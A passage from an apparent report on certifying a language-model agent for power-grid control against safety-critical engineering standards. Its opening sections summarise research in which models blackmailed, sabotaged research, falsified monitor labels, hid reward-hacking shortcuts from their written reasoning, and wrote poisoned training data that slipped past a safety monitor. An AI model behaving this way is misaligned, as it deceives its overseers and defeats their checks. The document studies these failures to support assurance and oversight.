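More recently, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop and test training methods against ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the misbehaviour on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours to work on the same problem.

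This is good evidence that training can carry over to new examples of a known problem. The unused tests differed from the training cases in scenario, subject or format, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner deliberately kept the underlying cause the same. They point out that one kind of failure can have several causes, and that a fix for one cause may not work for another. An agent trained not to misread alarms might therefore do better with unfamiliar alarms and still send dangerous orders because of time pressure.

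### When good behaviour carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training a model not to misbehave when it has the chance. The researchers averaged results across three fictional workplace situations in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

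| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with this reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

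The advice examples were the least like the test, because in them a user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, whereas in the test the model faces the dilemma and can act. Even so, training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about temptations like those in the test. The advice-trained model also did best on a separate, broader audit. Training on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits.

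The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered a lot. As a last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left this step out, the model misbehaved in 19% of runs instead of about 1%. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

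By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they took the obvious approach and trained on cases like the test. They then tried many other datasets and found that training on one of them generalised much better. So some training generalises well, but researchers usually have to run the experiment to find out which.

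Trying many datasets also makes the best result look better than it is. Suppose a developer trains a model on each of 20 datasets, none of which makes any difference, so every model fails 10% of the time. If each model is tested 100 times, the best will typically fail only about 5% of its tests by luck. This effect is too small to explain a fall from 22% to 1%, but a dataset chosen for its score on one test may suit that test especially well. The separate audit is therefore better evidence that the ethical advice helped in general.

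Training on good examples can make models behave worse. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers trained four models on well-behaved answers in three subject areas. Misbehaviour rose in the same subject area every time, though it mostly did not spread to others. How far bad habits spread is also unclear. The experiments in *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* provide some evidence that rewarding fairly harmless cheating makes models cheat elsewhere. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, however, researchers trained two larger open models on programming tasks that allowed cheating and reported no egregious misalignment.

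If people could predict such effects, an assessor might learn a lot from a record of the training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with over 5,000 questions about how particular datasets would affect 17 models. Leading AI models did poorly when the researchers simply asked them for predictions. The researchers think people could predict many failures before training, but not yet reliably enough to decide which data to use. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If this method became reliable, developers could start to explain why a model should behave well, as engineers can explain why an interlock should work.

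For now, new tests keep finding new problems. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models trained with broader methods. In 2026, Anthropic researchers published scenarios in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels for monitoring AI systems.

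### When training spoils the evidence

Training can also make misbehaviour harder to detect. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. One reason is a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (tricks that earn a good score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the reasoning as well.

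*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run without the pressure applied in this one, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

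If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, but those it discussed openly would have fallen from 89 to 80, so someone who read only its reasoning would have seen an improvement.

A grid operator could have the same problem if the developer penalised the agent for writing that it would skip a safety check. Fewer mentions in the logs might mean that the agent skipped fewer checks, or only that it had stopped mentioning them. To tell which, the operator would need evidence that was not used in training, such as the grid's record of which checks took place. The same problem affects tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on cases like those in a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common in general.

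Training data can also introduce hidden faults, and screening does not reliably remove them. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write data that would pass a safety monitor but still make a small research model misbehave. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. The researchers deliberately gave it an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor, and developers have other defences besides screening.

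Adding harmless data does not necessarily make training safer. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that harmful examples with little effect by themselves can implant a hidden fault once developers mix in harmless ones. Testing each batch of data separately therefore does not show that the combination is safe.

Neither study shows that hidden faults are common in commercial models. But if a rare combination of alarms triggered such a fault, simulated emergencies without that combination would not reveal it.

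### Which training records could count in a certificate?

The most useful evidence would be the agent's results on whole families of situations kept out of its training. Before training starts, an independent body could sort simulated emergencies by cause, such as overvoltage, a cyberattack or faulty sensors, and withhold some families so that the developer could not use them to train the agent or to choose between versions of it. Withholding only a few scenarios from every family would give weaker evidence, because the agent would already have trained on the same causes.

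For claims about unfamiliar causes, the number of families tested matters more than the number of runs. If the agent meets its limit in all ten held-out families, then with 95% confidence it could still miss the limit in up to 26% of similar families, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. If one emergency in 100 has an unfamiliar cause and the agent always fails in 26% of those, its failure rate from these alone would be 2.6×10⁻³, 52 times the whole emergency limit.

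On the same assumptions, the model would need good results in about 600 held-out families to bring that figure within the limit. Engineers might struggle to think of 600 different causes of a grid emergency, and the ones they thought of might not be typical of future surprises. Ten families are still well worth testing, because a failure in even one would show that the training had not carried over.

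Auditors who have not seen the training data are less likely to write scenarios that resemble the developer's examples, so their audits would add a different kind of evidence. Once the scenarios are final, someone should compare them with the training data and discard any close matches.

The auditors could report how hard they searched, as Ziegler and colleagues did. If ten auditors each searched for 40 hours without finding a failure, they could say with 95% confidence that such a team finds an average of fewer than one failure per 133 hours of combined work. This figure doesn't measure how often the model would fail in real emergencies, and it depends on who searches. Ziegler and colleagues found more blatant failures than their contractors had, partly because they searched differently.

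Chance affects training, for example through the order of the examples, so a finding is more convincing when it is repeated across several runs. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports four reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model. Training strengthened a tendency to behave differently under supervision, although the reward did not favour scheming. However, all four runs could share a flaw from the starting model.

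A few safe training runs are only weak evidence that retraining would produce another safe agent. If a developer trained the grid agent four times and got a safe agent every time, the training method could still produce an unsafe one in up to 53% of future runs, at 95% confidence. Getting that upper bound below 5% would take 59 safe runs in a row.

An assessor would need a full training log to judge any of these records. It should list the data, the rejected versions and every test or monitor whose results influenced the model. If the log showed that training had applied a penalty to the agent's written reasoning, the assessor would know not to treat a lack of worrying statements in that reasoning as a sign of safety.

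## Which standards from safety-critical engineering carry over?

Other industries already have rules for which records an assessor needs and how much evidence is enough. Engineers wrote most of these rules for software that people design line by line. Some make no sense for a language model, while others apply with little change.

### The four levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and standards for machinery, chemical plants and nuclear power build on it. Its basic unit is the *safety function*, which brings equipment to a safe state when a particular hazard arises, for example by opening a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. A risk assessment determines how much the function must reduce the risk. In an example from IEC (2022), an accident would kill someone about once in ten years without the function, and about once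 in 800 years if the function reduces the risk by a factor of 80.

The required reduction determines the function's *safety integrity level*, one of four grades, each covering a range of failure rates. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate how much failure-free operation would demonstrate the least strict rate in each level. The last two columns give their results for 95% confidence.

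| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Demands without failure | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 30 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 300 | 3 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 30,000 | 300 million |

The grid agent's emergency limit of 5×10⁻⁵ falls in level 4, the strictest, on the per-demand scale. However, the 2010 edition applies that scale only to functions that have to act at most once a year, and the agent meets two emergencies a year. On the hourly scale, one catastrophic error in 10,000 years is 1.1×10⁻⁸ an hour, which is just inside level 3. The routine limit of 10⁻¹⁰ per request gives the same hourly rate, because routine requests and emergencies have the same yearly allowance. An assessor would be wise to choose level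 4, since the hourly rate is only 14% above the limit for that level.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, also sets the lowest failure target that a single system can claim, at 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The draft describes these limits as what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. If 1,000 grid operators shared one limit, each agent's allowance would be 5×10⁻⁸ per emergency, which is 200 times lower than the per-demand limit. No single system could claim that rate under the standard, so the operators would have to combine several.

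### Why the level governs the work as well as the rate

Engineers can measure how quickly relays and valves wear out. Designers in the 1970s concentrated on such random hardware failures, according to the IEC. As systems became more complex, they had to pay more attention to *systematic failures*, which come from mistakes in the specification, design, code or maintenance. These failures were the main reason for introducing safety integrity levels.

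IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The investigators attributed 44% of them mainly to the specification, 20% to changes after the system entered service and 15% to design and implementation. The sample is small, but the findings suggest that a system can do exactly what its specification requires and still be dangerous.

Engineers generally can't calculate the probability of a systematic failure, so the standard requires more rigorous work at higher levels. IEC's draft of the software part covers specification, architecture, detailed design, coding, testing and later changes, and includes a binding annex on choosing techniques. A developer who has met all the requirements for a level may claim the failure rate associated with it.

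Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that each level comes with a reliability figure, yet the standard does not require anyone to demonstrate that figure for the software. They know of very few cases in which someone has done so to an assessor's satisfaction.

The arrangement relies on long experience showing that careful methods produce reliable conventional software. No comparable experience shows that any way of training a language model achieves a failure rate of 5×10⁻⁵. A developer could therefore follow every applicable clause when building the grid agent and still have no good reason to claim level 4.

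The level also belongs to a function in a particular application. The software company itemis points out that buying a device described as "SIL 3 capable" does not make the whole function level 3. So a developer could not obtain a level for a language model in general and pass it on to every customer.

### Statistical evidence under Annex D

Annex D of Part 7 lets engineers argue from the operating record of existing software that has run for a long time, using the same mathematics as a count of clean tests. Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers would like to "put in the numbers" and read off a level, which generally does not work.

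In one of their scenarios, a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours from an operating system, over three times what level 3 requires. But the operating system keeps information in memory from start-up to shutdown, so everything it receives in between counts as one long input. Hardly any of those inputs will recur exactly, so the record provides little evidence about how the system will handle future ones.

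The statistical argument requires future inputs to have the same distribution as past ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar distribution is not enough. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. The operating record doesn't include this combination because maintainers did not count it as normal use. If it occurs in a new application, the software enters maintenance mode and stops doing its job. Countless inputs might have a similar effect on a language model, including text an attacker wrote.

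Hidden influences can also invalidate the record. Developers once assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer. For the grid agent, the hidden influence might be server load or an unannounced update by the model's supplier.

Ladkin and Littlewood also restrict the method to software that is deterministic and carries nothing over from one demand to the next. A language model that samples its output is not deterministic, but it can still meet the formula's requirement that each demand be an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Memory is a bigger problem, because an agent that keeps notes from one emergency may handle the next one differently, so its demands are no longer independent.

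Some nuclear protection systems avoid this by returning to a fixed starting state after each use. The grid operator could do the same by starting the agent in every emergency with the same model version, the same instructions and an empty memory. Current measurements and recent alarms would then be part of the input. This would not solve the problem of unfamiliar emergencies, but it would remove one objection to counting the clean runs.

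The 2010 second edition of IEC 61508 is still in force. The third edition includes a revised Annex D with new explanations and examples, according to IEC (2026), and voting on that part closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### Where AI fits in functional safety

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 sorts AI software into three classes, following the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces in full. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II covers AI that needs additional methods to reduce risk as much as necessary. Class III covers AI for which no known methods are sufficient.

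The draft applies to class I, and to class II when used with a newer document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III software, although the safety integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

The technical report also sorts AI by how people use it. At usage level A1, the AI can make automated decisions within a safety-related system, as the grid agent would in an emergency. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act. The agent's routine work belongs at this level, because a bad switching order could trip lines and trigger the protection equipment. At level D, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function so that it cannot affect it.

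The report found no adequate methods for class III at usage levels A to C, so only level D remains. According to the report, deep-learning models will probably fall mostly into class II or III. Because the definition of class II refers to the necessary reduction in risk, a model's class may depend on the reliability claimed for it. If the agent were allowed to fail in one of every 100 emergencies, testing it in 300 realistic simulated emergencies might provide enough additional evidence to put it in class II. With a limit of 5×10⁻⁵, it looks much more like class III.

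The report explains why ordinary verification fits machine learning poorly. Training data replaces the written specification, so an assessor cannot trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement. In conventional systems, engineers usually keep the remedies for different hazards separate and test each by itself. In a trained model, data added to address one hazard can change how the model handles another. If a developer added overvoltage examples to the grid agent's training, someone would have to retest its response to low voltage.

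What survives is the link between hazards and data. For each hazard, the report recommends checking four things:

- whether the data contain every relevant scenario
- whether the test data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario
- whether there are enough examples, and diverse enough ones
- whether the results stay stable when the input changes in ways that people would consider unimportant

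A grid operator could apply these checks separately to overvoltage, cyberattacks and faulty sensors. The checks would expose an emergency that the developer knew about but had left out of the tests.

TS 22440 turns this guidance into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says it covers all types of AI unless it states otherwise, with specific details on machine learning. Language models are therefore within its scope, but this doesn't mean it provides a method good enough for level 4.

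### Aviation and the 10⁻⁹ target

Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to be extremely improbable, which they interpret as a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby reconstructed this rate from the lifetime of a fleet, but the regulators' own guidance derives it from accident records. Older aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The guidance assumes about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, so each may contribute 10⁻⁹ per hour.

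The target is therefore a share of an overall risk budget, and testing cannot confirm in any practical amount of time that a system meets it. The budgeting method works for other technologies. If severe blackouts occur in Europe about once in 20 years and society accepts a 1% increase because of AI agents, all the agents together may cause one severe blackout every 2,000 years. Regulators could then divide that allowance among the operators and the ways an agent can fail.

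Levy and Perl describe how engineers apply the target. Under ARP4754, a guideline for developing aircraft systems, they analyse each function and decide how serious its failure would be. That severity determines how rigorously they must develop the software under DO-178C, a 2011 standard. DO-178C has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, 30 of which someone independent of the developer must verify, while level D has 26 and requires independent verification for only two.

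Most of the level A objectives concern verification, and much of that work relies on traceability. Engineers refine the system requirements into software requirements, then into requirements detailed enough to code from. All code must trace back to a requirement, and every requirement must lead to code and to a test. If a reviewer finds code that no requirement explains, the engineers must justify or remove it.

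They then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage*, in which the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program disconnects a line if the current is high and the breaker is ready, or if an operator presses a button. Four tests are enough:

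| Current high | Breaker ready | Button pressed | Line disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the current, the first and third only in the breaker, and the second and fourth only in the button. Trying every combination would take eight tests instead of four. With ten conditions, it would take 1,024 tests, when 11 are often enough.

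Code coverage provides almost no evidence about how a language model behaves. The code that runs a model repeats a few kinds of arithmetic over billions of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. One ordinary prompt, such as a question about the weather, runs nearly all of that code, so a developer could report excellent coverage without having tested how the model behaves in an emergency.

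A language model's weights determine its behaviour, and they cannot be traced to requirements. Nobody chose a particular weight to satisfy "Do not disconnect a line when its neighbour has failed". Training adjusted each weight slightly in response to many examples, and each weight affects many unrelated outputs. Removing every weight that no requirement explains would therefore remove the whole model.

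Mathematicians can prove properties of very small neural networks without such a trace. Levy and Perl describe proofs for networks of about 300 neurons built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The computation grows so quickly with network size that these methods become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, so they can't be used on language models.

Levy and Perl also report that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. That impressive record depends on what counts as a software failure. Bloomfield and Rushby list the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among accidents that arose from interactions between components, sometimes combined with a component fault. The aircraft's flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its requirements allowed. Tracing code to requirements protects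 against code that departs from them but not against bad requirements, and a grid agent would face both dangers.

### What aviation's new guidance covers

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, examined whether the existing rules could cover AI. Warwick reports in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that they could not, and that the industry needed new ways to show compliance. The committee has since worked on a standard for developing machine-learning systems, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

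In August 2025, SAE International (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in a 2024 concept paper, which Tan (2026) summarises in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*. The guidance classes systems that assist a person as level 1 and teams of people and AI as level 2, with sublevels that depend on what the AI does and how much authority the user keeps.

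The concept paper replaces some of the missing traceability with *learning assurance*. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and the corresponding tests on the way up. EASA's version is a W because it adds steps for managing data, training the model and verifying what it learned. An assessor can then trace a requirement to the data intended for training the behaviour and to the tests that check it, though not to particular weights.

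Learning assurance works best for a narrow function. In *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) say the industry wants to use machine learning for perception in poor visibility and for predicting efficient flight paths. For a system that finds runways in camera images, engineers can specify the runways, weather and distances that the data must cover. A language model, by contrast, learns from a vast collection of text that nobody assembled to meet requirements for a control room. The developer could apply learning assurance to the later training on grid tasks, but the model's earlier training would remain largely unexplained.

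None of this guidance yet provides a clear route to approving a language model for a critical function. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), the committee's taxonomy, concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, and the committee's report on how its standard would apply to reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. EUROCAE lists no document specifically about language models.

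EASA's levels depend on the system's role, so a language model that only advised people might fit level 1. Its developer would still have to provide the learning assurance. The same would apply to the grid agent as long as staff approved every order, but an agent that acted alone in an emergency would be well beyond level 1.

### Road vehicles and unknown hazards

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) adapts IEC 61508 to cars. It grades hazards from A to D, with D the strictest, according to how serious the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could prevent the harm. These grades do not convert directly into the four levels of IEC 61508, as itemis explains.

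The grades are lower for rarer situations, which could be misleading for a language model. If a failure could kill and the driver could do little about it, a situation that arises on almost every drive gets grade D, one that arises a few times a year gets B, and one that arises less than once a year gets A. With two emergencies a year, the grid agent's emergency function would get only grade B, even though the agent could do the most damage in emergencies.

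Engineers can reasonably give less weight to rare situations when they know how often those situations arise and the component is no more likely to fail in them. Neither condition holds for the agent. An assessor could keep the grading method, but should not use rarity as a reason to relax the requirements for emergencies.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers a different problem, in which every part of the vehicle works as designed but the design cannot cope with the situation. For example, a camera system might have no fault and still not recognise an overturned lorry. Language models can fail in the same way. When the grid agent misreads an overvoltage, it responds unsuitably even though no part of it is broken.

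The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers deal with the known hazards by changing the system's design or restricting its use. They then search for unknown hazards through analysis, varied simulations and long periods of driving, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past events that were the only one of their kind. If ten of 200 recorded emergencies were one of a kind, the next has about a 5% chance of being new, which is 1,000 times the agent's limit of 5×10⁻⁵. The agent may handle many new kinds correctly, but its record on familiar ones does not show that it will.

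For the estimate to fall to 5×10⁻⁵, a record of 60,000 real emergencies could contain at most three that were one of a kind. Car makers can collect data from millions of kilometres of ordinary driving, but grid operators have no comparable supply of emergencies. They can still use the same method to search for unknown hazards, but they lack the data to argue that few remain.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in cars and relates it to ISO 26262. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a provisional document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers vehicles without a human driver. It requires a safety case and independent assessment but sets no maximum failure rate.

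Developers of self-driving cars also define an *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. A grid operator could similarly restrict its agent to certain substations, commands and voltage ranges, and conventional code could check most of these limits. But an emergency often takes the grid outside its normal range. An agent restricted to normal voltages would have handed control to staff just as the Spanish overvoltage began, when they had little time to take over.

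### Nuclear power and medical devices

Nuclear engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to study accidents that have never happened. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and follow what happens as each safeguard works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that accident.

For the grid agent, one path might begin with two emergencies a year. Suppose that the agent sends a dangerous order in 1% of them, that staff miss the error 10% of the time, and that an interlock fails to block the order 2% of the time:

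2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 4×10⁻⁵ catastrophic errors a year

This is within the limit of 10⁻⁴. But if the staff rely on the same faulty measurements as the agent, they might miss half of its errors, and the result would be 2×10⁻⁴, twice the limit. The analysis is useful because whoever does it has to ask whether the staff's errors depend on the agent's.

Reactor analysts can often take failure rates from the records of thousands of similar pumps and valves. The agent has no such record, and a rate measured in storms may not apply to a cyberattack. The method still works if analysts estimate the agent's failure rate separately for each kind of emergency. If the agent always fails in one of them, that path will stand out. The result will not cover any kind of emergency that analysts leave off the list.

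Reactors usually also have more than one way to shut down, such as dropping control rods into the core or injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons. The two methods work on different principles, so one fault is unlikely to disable both. Two language models would not offer the same protection. Tan cites a comparison of more than 350 models whose errors were substantially correlated, even between large models from different developers.

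Medical regulators have a good way to handle software that keeps changing. In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on *predetermined change control plans* for devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they could introduce. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time.

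A plan for the grid agent might allow new alarm formats and minor retraining. Each new version would have to handle 60,000 simulated emergencies without a catastrophic error, and the operator would keep the old version ready as a backup. A new base model or a new type of command would need a fresh application.

The plan should also limit the number of attempts. An agent exactly at its failure limit has a 5% chance of passing the test, so if a developer tried 20 such versions, at least one would probably pass by luck. Even a fair pass would not show how retraining had changed the agent's behaviour in emergencies outside the simulator.

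Aviation and medicine also both require companies to report serious incidents so that others can learn from them. Reports of near misses would be especially valuable for the grid agent. If 1,000 operators each just met their limits, they would together expect about one catastrophic error every five years from both routes combined. Nobody yet knows how many dangerous orders people would stop in time for each catastrophe, but if the ratio were 100 to one, operators who shared their reports could study about 20 near misses a year.

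### Do the standards fit well enough to be useful?

The main objection is that these standards depend on a detailed understanding of the design, which nobody yet has for a language model. Without it, following the prescribed steps could produce a lot of documentation that gives very little reason for confidence.

Partial compliance could even mislead. The technical report on AI in functional safety puts the software libraries that run a neural network in class I, because engineers can review them like any other code. A supplier could certify those libraries and advertise the certificate, which would be accurate but would not cover the weights, the part most likely to produce a dangerous order.

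Defenders of the standards can reply that the standards constrain how people use a component more than what is inside it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers have long had to work with commercial products and "software of uncertain pedigree" whose design they could not examine. The engineers limited what the overall system relied on that software to do. The same approach could work for a language model, although its errors are harder to anticipate than those of an ordinary commercial product.

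Under IEC 61508, engineers who do not build a plant's control system as a safety system may not claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour for it, however good its record. For the agent's routine work, the lowest rate they could claim would be about one dangerous failure in 11 years. Separate safety functions would then have to reduce the risk by a factor of almost 900 to meet the limit of one in 10,000 years, which corresponds to safety integrity level 2.

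The evidence for the agent also becomes much easier to collect. Showing with 95% confidence that its dangerous failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ an hour takes 300,000 hours of operation without such a failure, or about 34 control rooms running for a year. Those control rooms would handle 34 million routine requests, whereas showing a rate below 10⁻¹⁰ per request would take 30 billion. This assumes that the operators notice every dangerous failure and don't change the model version.

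Tan applied similar reasoning to the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI system wrote the program that generated the wing's geometry. The program had to pass 23 fixed checks before it could be used, and it passed them all on the first attempt. Established engineering software then did the structural calculations. The calculated stresses looked acceptable, but one check on the calculation's accuracy was inconclusive, so the decision went to an engineer. This was one small demonstration of Tan's own method, and Tan does not claim that it certified the wing.

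The reply is convincing where people can check the output before it matters, or where stopping is safe. Routine switching often meets both conditions. The reply is weaker in a grid emergency, because blocking the agent's order does not stop the voltage from rising. A safety function in IEC 61508 is designed to achieve or maintain a safe state, but a collapsing grid may have no safe state that anyone can reach without quickly taking the right action.

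Some parts of the standards, such as hazard analysis, are useful even without a full understanding of the model. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that applied an established hazard-analysis method to a system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases, the researchers found previously unrecognised hazards in how people and institutions used the systems.

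| Element | Existing practice | What a grid operator could adopt | What still needs a new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | IEC 61508, ISO 21448, nuclear risk assessment | A list of how wrong orders, delays and refusals could each cause a blackout | Estimating the risk from kinds of emergency missing from the list |
| Limited operating domain | Self-driving cars | Fixed limits on substations, commands and voltages, enforced by conventional code | Handing over safely when an emergency crosses the limits |
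| Graded rigour | Levels in IEC 61508, DO-178C and ISO 26262 | Stricter evidence for switching orders than for alarm summaries | Showing that the methods for a level actually produce its failure rate |
| Independent assessment | IEC 61508, DO-178C, UL 4600 | Outside assessors who choose the held-out emergencies and inspect the training log | Judging a model whose workings the assessors cannot explain |
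| Change control | FDA change plans, IEC 61508 | A fixed model version, agreed tests for each update and a way to restore the old version | Deciding how much earlier evidence still applies after retraining |
| Incident reporting | Aviation, medical devices | Shared reports of dangerous orders, including those that staff or interlocks stopped | Estimating how many near misses correspond to one catastrophe |

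## Can the surrounding system make up for a model that cannot be certified?

If nobody can show that a language model meets a strict limit, its operator can try to stop its errors from causing harm. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two ways to assure a system that contains AI. In the *trustworthiness perspective*, developers make the model safe through careful training, testing and examination, and the safety argument relies on the model. In the *dependability perspective*, engineers expect the model to fail and surround it with simpler components that they know how to assure.

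The case for the dependability perspective is that engineers reach very low failure rates by understanding a design thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, but it is still possible for a small conventional program, which also doesn't change when the developer retrains the model. They complain that work from the trustworthiness perspective often fails to assess the possible harms realistically, or to ask how much confidence those harms call for.

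The case for making the model itself trustworthy is that some safeguards can't be simple. A program that stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians has to recognise pedestrians, which takes machine learning. Safeguards also protect only against harms that someone thought of, whereas a well-trained model might avoid others.

Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both approaches and describe a spectrum between them, according to how much the safety argument relies on the model. A safeguard may itself use machine learning, with a simpler safeguard checking it, and so on until the last one is conventional software.

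### What a simple guard can take over

A *guard* is a separate component that checks a model's output and can block or replace it. The grid operator could put a conventional program between its agent and the switches. For each command, the program would use the latest measurements to calculate the resulting line loads and voltages, and reject the command if any fell outside a fixed range, or envelope. Engineers could prove that the code performs this check correctly and that no command can bypass it.

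The chance of harm from a bad command is then a product:

chance of harm = chance that the agent sends a dangerous command × share of its dangerous commands that the guard lets through

Suppose the guard lets through one dangerous command in 1,000. The agent can then send a dangerous command in 5% of emergencies and still meet its limit of 5×10⁻⁵. Showing at 95% confidence that the agent stays below 5% takes about 60 simulated emergencies with no dangerous commands, instead of 60,000. Showing the guard's miss rate requires it to block another 3,000 dangerous commands without a miss. If the guard is a fast program, it could check those in an afternoon, and it would behave the same way in a test as in a real emergency.

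The 3,000 commands have to resemble the ones the agent would send, since a guard that stops random bad commands may miss plausible ones. If the agent were looking for gaps in the guard, a miss rate measured on accidental errors would not predict how often the guard would fail. A proof that covers every command would still hold, as long as the measurements and equations behind it were right.

Even with a perfect guard of this kind, disaster can still happen in several ways. For example, the model may fail to act, which gives the guard nothing to reject. The guard can also cause inaction by blocking good commands. If it wrongly blocks 1% of good commands and an emergency takes 20, there is an 18% chance that it will block at least one.

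The envelope is hardest to define in emergencies, when it matters most. During an overvoltage, a guard that allowed only commands that restored normal voltages would reject any first step that did not fix the problem at once. Engineers would have to allow commands that only improve the situation, and decide whether a command counts as an improvement if it lowers one voltage but overloads a line elsewhere.

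The agent can do harm through bad advice even if it issues no commands. It might tell staff that a real alarm is false, or send a neighbouring control room a misleading account of the disturbance. No formula can check free text for such errors, so the guard would have to be another language model. The operator could avoid some of these errors by limiting urgent messages to fixed forms that conventional code fills in from the measurements, but staff would lose the explanations that made a language model attractive.

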